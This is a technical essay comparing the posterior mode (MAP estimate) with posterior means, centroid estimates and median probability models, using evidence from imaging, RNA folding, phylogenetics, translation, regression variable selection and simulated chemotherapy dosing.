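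For a smooth density that vanishes quickly enough at the ends, the bound is easy to derive for one unknown. Adding the two versions of the loss cancels most of the terms and leaves

$$D_\phi(a,\theta) + D_\phi(\theta,a) = \big(\phi'(\theta)-\phi'(a)\big)(\theta-a).$$

If $a$ is the mode, $\phi'(a)$ is zero, and if $a$ is the mean, the average of $\theta - a$ is zero. In both cases the right-hand side averages $E[\theta\,\phi'(\theta)]$, which equals 1 by integration by parts, so each row of the table adds up to 1. Neither version can be negative, so neither can average more than 1. With $n$ unknowns the total is $n$.

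Pereyra reads the bound as a guarantee of stability, because the expected loss can't grow faster than the number of pixels, even when the data contain very little information about the image. This is reassuring about the mode, but it doesn't favour the mode over the mean or limit the error in ordinary units. For a normal posterior, the loss for each independent unknown is the squared error divided by twice the posterior variance. Its average is one half whatever the variance is, so a precise reconstruction and a very imprecise one can have the same expected loss.

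### A loss built from the posterior

The obvious objection is that this loss is derived from the posterior and can change with the data, whereas a decision theorist would base the loss on the harm that each error would do.

In the infection example, the test results greatly change how the losses from two mistakes compare. If one test out of ten is positive, estimating 0.9 when the truth is 0.8 has nearly five times the loss of estimating 0.2 when the truth is 0.1. If nine out of ten are positive, it has less than a tenth of the loss. But the harm these mistakes would do to patients doesn't depend on the test results.

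The loss also depends on the scale. An analyst who works with log-odds has a different $\phi$ and gets the mode on that scale, which corresponds to a rate of 0.167. The argument therefore supports both modes equally.

Pereyra acknowledges that choosing a loss after seeing the data is controversial, but replies that the choice here is how to summarise the posterior, and that it is reasonable to decide this afterwards. That is a fair defence of the mode as a summary. But if somebody will act on the estimate, the consequences of the action should determine the loss.

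The objection is weaker for the problems that Burger and Lucka studied. With a linear measurement and normal noise, the data affect only the constant and linear terms of $\phi$, and neither term affects a Bregman loss. The loss is therefore fixed before the data arrive, though it still depends on the prior and the noise level. Burger and Lucka see the dependence on the prior as an advantage, because researchers choose a prior that captures the most distinctive features of an image, which are often the features they most want to get right. For an image of bright spots, the positions may matter more than the exact brightness.

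Their prior for such an image has a density proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\sum_i|u_i|)$, where $u_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. The loss has one part for errors in the predicted data and one from this prior. For each pixel, the prior's part is zero if the estimate has the same sign as the truth. It is also zero if the estimate is exactly 0, however bright the true pixel is, so only the part for the predicted data penalises missing a real spot. Someone looking for faint stars would probably not choose this loss, even if they agreed that most of the sky is dark, because what is likely can differ from what matters to them.

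### Evidence from image reconstruction

In image reconstruction, the mode of a log-concave posterior is usually much faster to compute than the mean. Finding the mode is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can often solve efficiently even with more than a million unknowns, while the mean requires an integral over all the unknowns. Burger and Lucka complain that researchers often apologise for computing the mode even when their results are good.

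The priors in this field often make the mode and the mean behave differently. For a single pixel with a reading of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the mode is exactly 0 and the mean is about 0.50. The mode sets pixels with weak readings to zero, while the mean leaves a little brightness almost everywhere.

Burger and Lucka compared the estimates on several simulated problems. In one, they blurred an image of bright circular spots, added noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the blurred image's maximum, and reconstructed the image on a 1,025 by 1,025 pixel grid. The mode was very close to the original, but the mean was blurred and did not separate all the spots. They judged both estimates by eye and reported no error figures.

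Another problem was to recover a signal that equals 1 in the middle third of a line and 0 elsewhere. The prior penalised the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring points, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. This is a common way to favour flat regions with sharp edges. They then made the grid finer, up to 65,535 points:

| Strength of the prior | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Converges to a signal with sharp edges | Diverges |
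| Grows with the square root of the number of points | Becomes completely flat | Converges to a smooth curve |

They computed the diverging mean twice, with independent simulations, to check that it was not an error in the calculation.

The prior explains much of this. If $\lambda$ is fixed, the jump between neighbouring points has a prior variance of $2/\lambda^2$ however close together they are, so the signal is like a random walk that becomes more erratic as points are added. If $\lambda$ grows with the square root of the number of points, the total variance stays constant, but the signal then behaves like Brownian motion, which has no sharp edges. The prior affects the mode only through the penalty. With a fixed $\lambda$, a jump from 0 to 1 has the same penalty on every grid, but with a growing $\lambda$, the penalty eventually outweighs the data.

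So the mean diverges because the posterior does. The mode still gives a good picture, but it is hard to call it a summary of the posterior, which has no limit. It is better described as a penalised fit to the data, with the penalty chosen because it produces good edges.

The posterior mode and mean do not always differ. Burger and Lucka reconstructed a standard test image from a simulated X-ray scan with only 45 angles, using a prior on the image's wavelet coefficients, which describe its detail at different scales. Both estimates converged as the grid became finer, and they were nearly identical. Pereyra shows similar agreement for a radio image of the galaxy Cygnus A.

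In Pereyra's own denoising experiment, the noisy image had a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.6 decibels. The posterior mode raised it to 19.8 and the posterior mean to only 17.7, making the mean's squared error about 60% larger than the mode's. Pereyra chose this example to show how much the estimates can differ, so it is not typical.

The mean is guaranteed to have the smallest expected squared error of any estimate only if the prior and the noise model are right. With 65,536 pixels, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the prior probably describes the image badly. Burger and Lucka say that none of their true images fitted the priors they used either. Random images drawn from the prior for bright spots don't look like a few spots on a dark background.

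These experiments therefore mostly compare two ways of using a wrong model. The mode can do better when the prior is a rough device for removing noise, as is common. The experiments don't show that the mode would do better if the prior were accurate, and under squared error it can't do better on average. Burger and Lucka also cite work by Gribonval and others showing that a posterior mean under one prior is the mode under another. A good image is weak evidence for either rule in general, because the other rule could have produced the same image with a different prior.

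### What counts as a mode

As the grid becomes finer, the unknown approaches a function with infinitely many values. Spaces of functions have no ordinary volume, so the unknown has no ordinary density to maximise. Mathematicians instead compare the probabilities of small balls, each containing every function within a distance $r$ of its centre.

Klebanov, Lambley and Sullivan (2025), in *Classification of small-ball modes and maximum a posteriori estimators*, consider 282 ways to define a mode from such comparisons and find that only ten meet three requirements. For an ordinary continuous density, the mode must be where the density is highest. If some values, but only finitely many, have positive probability, the mode must be the most probable of them. If a distribution consists of two separate copies of the same shape with unequal weights, its modes must be those of the heavier copy.

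Two of the ten definitions closely match the issues in Bassett and Deride's counterexample. A point is a "strong" mode if, as the balls shrink, the probability of the ball around it approaches that of the most probable ball of the same size. For a "weak" mode, the ball around it only has to be at least as probable, in the same limit, as the ball around any other fixed point, which resembles Brand's comparison of two answers. The counterexample has a continuous density, so its mode is 0 under all ten definitions. The point 0 is a strong mode because its chance of success approaches the best possible chance, even though it never reaches it.

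The definitions can disagree when the density is infinite somewhere. Klebanov and colleagues construct a density with an infinite spike at zero and ever taller, narrower bumps farther out. For each bump, a ball around zero contains more probability than a ball of the same radius around the bump once the radius is small enough, so zero is a weak mode. But at every small radius, the ball around some bump contains more probability than the ball around zero, and as the radius shrinks, the probability around zero becomes a vanishing fraction of the probability in the best ball. A person with a small tolerance would therefore do much worse by naming the weak mode than by naming the best answer for that tolerance, unlike in Bassett and Deride's example.

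That person would choose the centre of the most probable ball of a fixed radius, a rule that fails all three requirements. For example, if two values each have probability one half and are slightly less than $2r$ apart, the point midway between them is certain to be within $r$ of the true value, but it cannot be the true value. Whether this counts against the rule depends on whether the person wants to be exactly right or only close.

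Even under the ten accepted definitions, two separate regions can each have a mode while the distribution covering both has none, because the better candidate keeps changing as the radius shrinks.

But for many practical problems, the choice of definition makes no difference. Klebanov and colleagues prove that all ten definitions agree if the prior is Gaussian, the data are finitely many measurements with Gaussian noise, and the predicted measurements do not change too abruptly with the unknown. This covers many reconstruction problems, but not those with the non-Gaussian priors for spots and edges, where the mode and the mean differed most.

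## How the most probable answer performs in practice

Most of the examples that favoured the MAP estimate had only a few possible answers. Real problems often have far more, because each answer has many parts, such as all the base pairs in a folded molecule. The most probable answer can then differ greatly from nearly all the other plausible ones.

### Ninety yes-or-no sites

Suppose a biologist wants to know which of 90 sites on a stretch of DNA bind a certain protein. An answer is a string of 90 entries, each yes or no. With probability 0.10, the protein binds at every site. Otherwise it binds at exactly one site, and each string with a single yes has a probability of 0.01.

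The MAP estimate is the all-yes string, which is ten times as probable as any other. But with probability 0.90 the true string has a single yes, and the MAP estimate is then wrong about 89 sites, so it gets $0.90 \times 89 = 80.1$ sites wrong on average. The all-no string gets one site wrong with probability 0.90 and all 90 wrong with probability 0.10, for an average of 9.9, even though it cannot be the true string.

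| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Average number of wrong sites | Chance of at most one wrong site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes (MAP estimate) | 0.10 | 80.1 | 0.10 |
| A single yes | 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.01 |
| All no | 0 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The MAP estimate would still perform poorly if the answer had to be a possible string, because any string with a single yes is possible and has only 10.7 wrong sites on average.

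Someone who needs the whole string to be right should still answer all yes. But if one wrong site out of 90 is acceptable, the all-no string succeeds with probability 0.90, while the MAP estimate still succeeds with probability 0.10.

### Centroid estimates

The all-no string is an example of a centroid estimate, the answer with the fewest wrong parts on average. If $p_i$ is the posterior probability that site $i$ binds the protein, the expected number of wrong sites is

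$$\sum_{\text{sites answered yes}} (1-p_i) \;+\; \sum_{\text{sites answered no}} p_i.$$

Each site contributes separately, so it is best to answer yes wherever $p_i$ is above one half. In the example, every site has $p_i = 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11$, so the centroid is no at every site. This rule applies a version of the posterior median to one site at a time.

The centroid and the MAP estimate often agree. If one string has a probability above one half, each of its entries does too, so the string is also the centroid. The two estimates also agree if the sites are independent, because the most probable string then consists of the most probable entry at each site. In the 90-site example the sites are strongly dependent, since two yeses would imply a yes at every site.

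The centroid also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a binding site is $\gamma$ times as bad as reporting a false one, it is best to answer yes wherever $p_i$ is above $1/(1+\gamma)$. In the example, the answer becomes all yes once $\gamma$ exceeds about 8.1. A biologist who badly wants to avoid missing any site could therefore reach the MAP estimate without caring whether the whole string is right.

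Luis Carvalho and Charles Lawrence made the general case for centroids in 2008, arguing that there is no good reason to expect the most probable answer to represent the others unless its probability is close to 1. *Bayesian Centroid Estimation for Motif Discovery* applies their method to the search for binding sites in DNA. The paper favors the centroid over the MAP estimate in principle because biologists commonly measure accuracy site by site.

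Most comparisons use a measure of this kind, which gives the centroid an advantage. If the posterior is right, no other estimate can score better on average on the measure that the centroid minimises. A test that counted only exact hits would favour the MAP estimate in the same way, but it would often need a very large sample. With posteriors like the one in the insulin example, where the two most probable values had probabilities of 0.010 and 0.009, a researcher would need about 76,000 problems for the expected difference in hit rates to be twice its standard error.

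### RNA structures

RNA is a chain of bases that folds as some of them pair up. Folding programs estimate the free energy $E$ of each possible structure and give it a probability proportional to $e^{-E/RT}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $R$ is a constant. Many programs report the structure with the lowest energy, which is the most probable one and therefore the MAP estimate.

The lowest-energy structure is the most probable one, but its probability can be very low. At body temperature, a structure whose energy is 1 kilocalorie per mole higher is about a fifth as probable. If 1,000 other structures are within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the lowest-energy structure, its probability is at most about 0.5%.

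The centroid is the structure with the smallest average distance from all the others, weighted by their probabilities. In the paper on *RNAalifold*, a program that predicts a common structure for several related molecules, this distance is measured in base pairs, which gives the same sum as for the binding sites. The centroid contains every pair with a probability above one half. Any two such pairs occur together in at least one possible structure, because their probabilities add up to more than 1. Under the usual folding rules, a set of pairs forms a valid structure if every two of them are compatible, so the centroid is always a valid structure.

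Ye Ding, Chi Yu Chan and Charles Lawrence compared centroids with lowest-energy structures in 2005, using several types of RNA with known structures. The centroids had 30% fewer errors among their predicted pairs and contained slightly more of the true pairs. This is an improvement for someone who plans to test individual pairs in a laboratory, but the comparison was of individual pairs, not whole structures.

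Later comparisons gave mostly similar results. *Lost in folding space* measured how far several programs' predictions were from reference structures, and CentroidFold's were the closest. Details of the energy model also mattered, as predictions from another program, UNAFOLD, were 17% closer to the reference structures when its model included the energy of unpaired bases next to a paired stretch.

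Differences between models also make it harder to isolate the effect of the estimator. *Prediction of RNA secondary structure by maximizing pseudo-expected accuracy* describes a method that chooses the structure with the best approximate expected score on standard measures of pair accuracy. The method did much better than three established programs that each return a single structure. One of the three was Sfold, through which Ding and colleagues had released their centroids, so the result is not simply evidence against the MAP estimate. The method did slightly better than a weighted centroid with one folding model and slightly worse with another.

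Centroids can fail when the posterior contains two incompatible groups of structures. Suppose the groups have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a researcher who wants to miss few pairs accepts any pair with a probability above 0.3. Pairs from both groups then qualify, and the prediction may combine pairs that rarely occur together. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* warns of such "chimeric" structures, which can have a very high free energy.

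To address this problem, Ding and colleagues sorted the structures into clusters and found a centroid for each. The best cluster centroid was more accurate than the centroid of all the structures, but they identified it by comparing it with the known structure, which would not be available in a real prediction. Still, reporting a few cluster centroids with their probabilities would preserve alternatives that a single centroid might blend together.

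### Evolutionary trees

Biologists who reconstruct how species are related face an even larger set of possible answers. If every branching point has two branches, there are about 34 million possible rooted trees for 10 species and about $8 \times 10^{21}$ for 20.

Programs usually draw a sample of trees from the posterior. If the most probable tree has a probability of one in 10,000, it will appear once on average in a sample of 10,000, and many other trees may appear about as often. The most frequent tree in the sample may then owe its position only to chance. The probability of a clade, a group made up of an ancestor and all its descendants, is much easier to estimate because many different trees contain the same clade.

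The majority-rule consensus tree contains every clade with a probability above one half. These clades always fit together in one tree, for the same reason that the pairs in an RNA centroid do. If the distance between two trees is the number of clades that appear in one but not the other, the consensus tree has the smallest expected distance from the true tree. It may leave some relationships unresolved, which is sensible if nobody knows which species split off first. However, a researcher may need a fully resolved tree for later work.

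*Point estimates in phylogenetic reconstructions* (2013) accepts that decision theory can justify the consensus tree, but proposes a mean or median tree instead. It uses a geometric distance that accounts for both branching order and branch lengths, and shows in a simple example that the mean or median can reflect uncertainty about branching order.

In *Bayes estimators for phylogenetic reconstruction*, Huggins, Li and colleagues (2009) chose the tree with the smallest average distance from the trees in the posterior sample. It was closer to the true tree than the trees produced by maximum likelihood and by neighbour joining, which repeatedly groups species by how different their sequences are. This supports minimising expected distance when the goal is a tree close to the true one. But neither of the other trees was the MAP tree, and maximum likelihood ignores the prior, so the comparison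 is only indirect evidence against the MAP estimate.

More recent work has restored some support for using the most probable tree as an estimate. In 2025, Lars Berling and colleagues published a method that uses the clades in the posterior sample to fit a probability distribution over trees, including trees that never appeared in the sample. The method reports the most probable tree under this distribution. In simulations, this tree was at least as close to the true tree as the standard summary trees were, and often closer, though the best method depended on the sample size and the difficulty of the problem.

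This suggests that some of the trouble with the MAP tree comes from having to find it in a limited sample. However, the score was again distance from the true tree, and the fitted distribution depends on clade probabilities, as the consensus tree does. The success of Berling's method therefore doesn't show that the most probable tree in the original posterior would do equally well.

With enough data, the choice of estimator stops mattering. *Consistency of Bayesian inference of resolved phylogenetic trees* (2010) considers what happens as DNA sequences get longer and the posterior probability of the true tree approaches 1. A false clade appears only in false trees, whose total probability approaches 0, so the clade's probability approaches 0 too. The MAP tree and the tree built from the best-supported clades therefore both converge to the true tree.

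### Translations

In machine translation, the possible answers are whole sentences. Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued in 2020 that translation models spread their probability over so many sentences that even the most probable one has very little and can be a poor translation. They proposed sampling many translations and choosing the one most similar on average to the rest, much like a centroid. In 2022, Markus Freitag and colleagues tried this with a learned measure of translation quality, and human judges preferred the results to those of a standard search for high-probability translations. The human judgement matters because a method that maximises a quality score will do well on that score. General-purpose language models now do much of the world's translation, and they usually generate it piece by piece, without searching for the most probable whole sentence.

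### Choosing variables for prediction

When statisticians choose which variables to include in a regression, the most probable model is often not the best for prediction, as Barbieri and Berger (2004) showed in *Optimal predictive model selection*. They measured squared prediction error and assumed that some outside constraint required a single model, since averaging over the models would otherwise predict better.

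Their alternative is the median probability model, which contains every variable whose inclusion probability is at least one half. A variable's inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of the models that contain it. This selection rule is the centroid rule applied to variables instead of binding sites.

The reason it works is clearest when the variables are uncorrelated and a variable's estimated coefficient is the same in every model that includes it. Let $b_i$ be the coefficient of variable $i$, $p_i$ its inclusion probability and $q_i$ its average squared value in future cases. Model averaging in effect multiplies each coefficient by $p_i$, while a single model has to multiply it by $l_i$, which is 1 if the variable is in the model and 0 if it is not. The single model's extra expected loss is therefore

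$$\sum_i b_i^2\, q_i\, (l_i - p_i)^2,$$

and the best choice is to round each $p_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Barbieri and Berger also proved the result for some correlated variables, provided that the models form a sequence in which each adds variables to the one before.

They illustrated the difference with a well-known set of 13 measurements of the heat that cement gives off as it hardens, with four ingredients as possible explanatory variables. The inclusion probabilities were 0.95, 0.73, 0.43 and 0.55, so the median probability model contains variables 1, 2 and 4. The six most probable models were:

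| Variables in the model | Posterior probability | Extra loss compared with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (most probable) | 0.275 | 8.19 |
| 1, 2, 4 (median probability) | 0.191 | 0.18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.171 | 1.21 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.160 | 1.71 |
| 1, 4 | 0.108 | 29.73 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.050 | 0.47 |

Even the model with all four variables, which had a probability of only 0.05, had a much smaller extra loss than the most probable model. But these losses omit the random error that no model can predict, so the models' total prediction errors would differ by a much smaller factor. They are also expected losses under the posterior, not errors measured on new batches of cement.

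The most probable model can also be sensitive to the prior. Barbieri and Berger repeated the analysis with four nested models. When all four had equal prior probabilities, the model with variables 1, 3 and 4 was the most probable, at 0.504. When the prior favoured smaller models, the model with only variables 1 and 4 was the most probable, at 0.450, compared with 0.446 for the model with variables 1, 3 and 4. Under both priors, the median probability model contained variables 1, 3 and 4 and had the lowest expected loss.

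Barbieri and Berger also ran a simulation in which they knew the truth. They generated noisy observations of the function $-\log(1-x)$, which none of the candidate polynomial models could match exactly, and scored each estimate by its squared distance from the function. They used three priors for the coefficients, and averaged the results over 1,000 simulated data sets for each of the following sample sizes:

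| Method | Average loss, 30 observations | Average loss, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable model | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.47 to 0.54 |
| Median probability model | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.43 to 0.51 |
| Averaging over models | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.44 to 0.47 |

With the same prior, the median probability model's loss was 2% to 10% lower than the most probable model's, a useful but modest improvement. The most probable model still did better than the models chosen by AIC and BIC, two popular model selection criteria, though partly because it used better estimates of the coefficients.

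The most probable model and the median probability model are often the same. In a chemical experiment with two factors, the most probable model had a probability of about 0.6, so it was necessarily the median probability model too. Barbieri and Berger say that, in their experience, the median probability model usually predicts considerably better when the two differ. They also discuss cases where it fails, such as when every candidate model has exactly one variable. If three such models each have a probability of one third, every inclusion probability is below one half, so the median probability model leaves out all three variables, even though one of them certainly belongs in the model.

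None of these results concerns identifying the true model. A scientist who wants to know exactly which ingredients affect the heat, and for whom a nearly correct list is useless, still has reason to choose the most probable model. But its probability is only 0.275, so the scientist should not be very confident in it.

### Drug doses

Brand wants dosing software to commit to one diagnosis and base the whole treatment on it. No trial in patients appears to have tested this directly, but simulations of chemotherapy have compared doses based on a patient's most probable characteristics with doses based on the whole posterior.

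The comparison matters in practice because MAP-based software is already in use. *Model-Informed Precision Dosing of Vancomycin in Hospitalized Children* describes how a children's hospital introduced a commercial program that combines a model of how children's bodies process vancomycin with measurements from the individual patient.

*Bayesian data assimilation to support informed decision-making in individualised chemotherapy* (Maier, Hartung and colleagues, 2019) considers neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells called neutrophils. Chemotherapy often causes it, and doctors grade it from 0 to 4. Grade 4 exposes patients to life-threatening infections, but grade 0 is also undesirable because patients without neutropenia tend to have worse outcomes.

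The task was to choose the third dose of the drug paclitaxel for a simulated patient who had already received two cycles. With the dose reduced by 15%, the posterior probability was 96% for grades 1 to 3, 3% for grade 0 and 1% for grade 4. With the standard dose, the probability of grade 4 was 8%. The MAP-based forecast was grade 2 for both the standard dose and a dose 10% higher, so it could not help a doctor choose between them.

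The forecast for a 30% reduction was worse. The MAP-based method predicted grade 0, which would mean the treatment was probably ineffective. But grade 0 had a posterior probability of only 15%, while grades 1 and 2 together had 74%, so at least one of them was much more probable than grade 0.

The method made this mistake because it found the most probable values of the patient's biological parameters and then calculated the grade they would produce. The parameters are continuous, so this "MAP estimate" is the mode of a density, and it does not generally lead to the most probable grade, for the same reason that the mode changes between probabilities and log-odds. Brand's theorem does not support this procedure, but it would support naming the most probable grade for each dose, which requires adding up the probabilities of all the parameter values that lead to that grade.

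Putting error bars around the mode did not solve the problem. Maier and colleagues approximated the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the mode, but this underestimated one patient's risk of grade 4 and allowed some parameters to take impossible negative values.

*Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology* (Maier, Hartung and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger simulation, of six cycles of paclitaxel in 1,000 virtual patients. With MAP-based dosing, the share of patients with grade 4 neutropenia rose from 10.5% in the first cycle to 23.5% in the sixth, even though the software had more data on each patient by then. Dosing based on the whole posterior considerably reduced both grade 4 and grade 0 neutropenia in the later cycles.

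The two methods had different objectives, which may explain part of the difference in their results. The full-posterior method minimised the probability of grade 0 plus twice the probability of grade 4. The MAP-based method maximised a score for the predicted lowest cell count, which Maier and colleagues designed to reflect similar priorities. When it instead minimised the squared deviation from a fixed target cell count, 22% of patients had grade 4 in the first cycle and 41.5% in the sixth. A poor objective can therefore do a lot of harm even when the estimate of the patient's characteristics is the same.

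The simulations also favoured the full posterior because the same model generated the patients and chose the doses, whereas real patients may differ from the model. The simulation overestimated how often grade 4 occurred under standard dosing in an actual trial. The paper attributes this to doctors in the trial also reducing doses because of other side effects.

These studies are strong evidence against basing a dose on a density mode when the full posterior is available. They are weaker evidence against Brand's proposal, which concerns a choice between distinct diagnoses. The full-posterior method partly resembles error intolerance, because it treats grades 1, 2 and 3 as equally successful and gives no credit for narrowly missing that range, although it counts grade 4 as twice as bad as grade 0. The main difference is that it applies this standard to the patient's outcome rather than to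 whether the software has described the patient correctly.

### Message-length methods

Evidence for the MAP and Wallace-Freeman estimates comes mainly from research on minimum message length. Brand cites nine studies from 2014 to 2021 as recent examples of success with the MAP estimate on discrete problems and the Wallace-Freeman estimate on continuous ones. They include work on clustering count data, grouping bank-card customers, classifying text, describing how proteins fold and analysing many short time series.

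The list shows that the methods are useful in a wide range of problems, but Brand gives no figures and adds no experiments. Success in an application also does not show that error intolerance was the reason. A clustering method, for example, has to choose the number of clusters, estimate their properties and search a huge number of possible groupings, and it could beat a rival by doing any of these better. A fair test would keep the model, prior and search method the same and change only the final choice of estimate.

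The posterior mean can mislead in clustering if used carelessly. Suppose the data clearly form two groups, centred at 0 and 10. Because the numbering of the groups is arbitrary, the posterior mean for each centre is 5, where there may be no data. The MAP estimate, or a corrected density mode, keeps the two centres separate.

A centroid can avoid the numbering problem if it is computed from the probability that each pair of items belongs together, but the most probable answers for different pairs may conflict. Suppose that, of three items A, B and C, only A and B belong together with probability 0.4, only B and C with probability 0.4, and all three with probability 0.2. The probability of belonging together is then 0.6 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 0.2 for A and C. No grouping matches all three majorities, because putting A with B and B with C also puts A with C. The two groupings with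 the fewest expected errors, A with B and B with C, are also the two most probable. So even a researcher who scores pairs may end up with a MAP estimate when the parts of an answer have to fit together.

The short time series are a natural application for the Wallace-Freeman estimate. If each series has its own unknown mean, the number of unknowns grows with the data, as in the Neyman-Scott problem. Under the usual prior for that problem, the Wallace-Freeman estimate and the posterior mean both did better than the density mode, so good results on such data would not be evidence that the Wallace-Freeman estimate is better than the posterior mean.

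The Wallace-Freeman estimate did less well in Webb and Petitjean's 2016 study. Brand attributes this to the task, which rewarded the best fit for later inferences, and adds that message-length theory alone would not have predicted the poor result. The explanation is plausible, but Brand offered it after the result was known, and it would be more convincing if it correctly predicted a new one. Researchers could test it by applying several estimators to simulated data with a known answer, and scoring each on how often it finds exactly the right model and how well its chosen model serves later inferences. If Brand is right, the Wallace-Freeman estimate should do better against its rivals on the first score than on the second. If it did badly on both, the task alone would not explain Webb and Petitjean's result.
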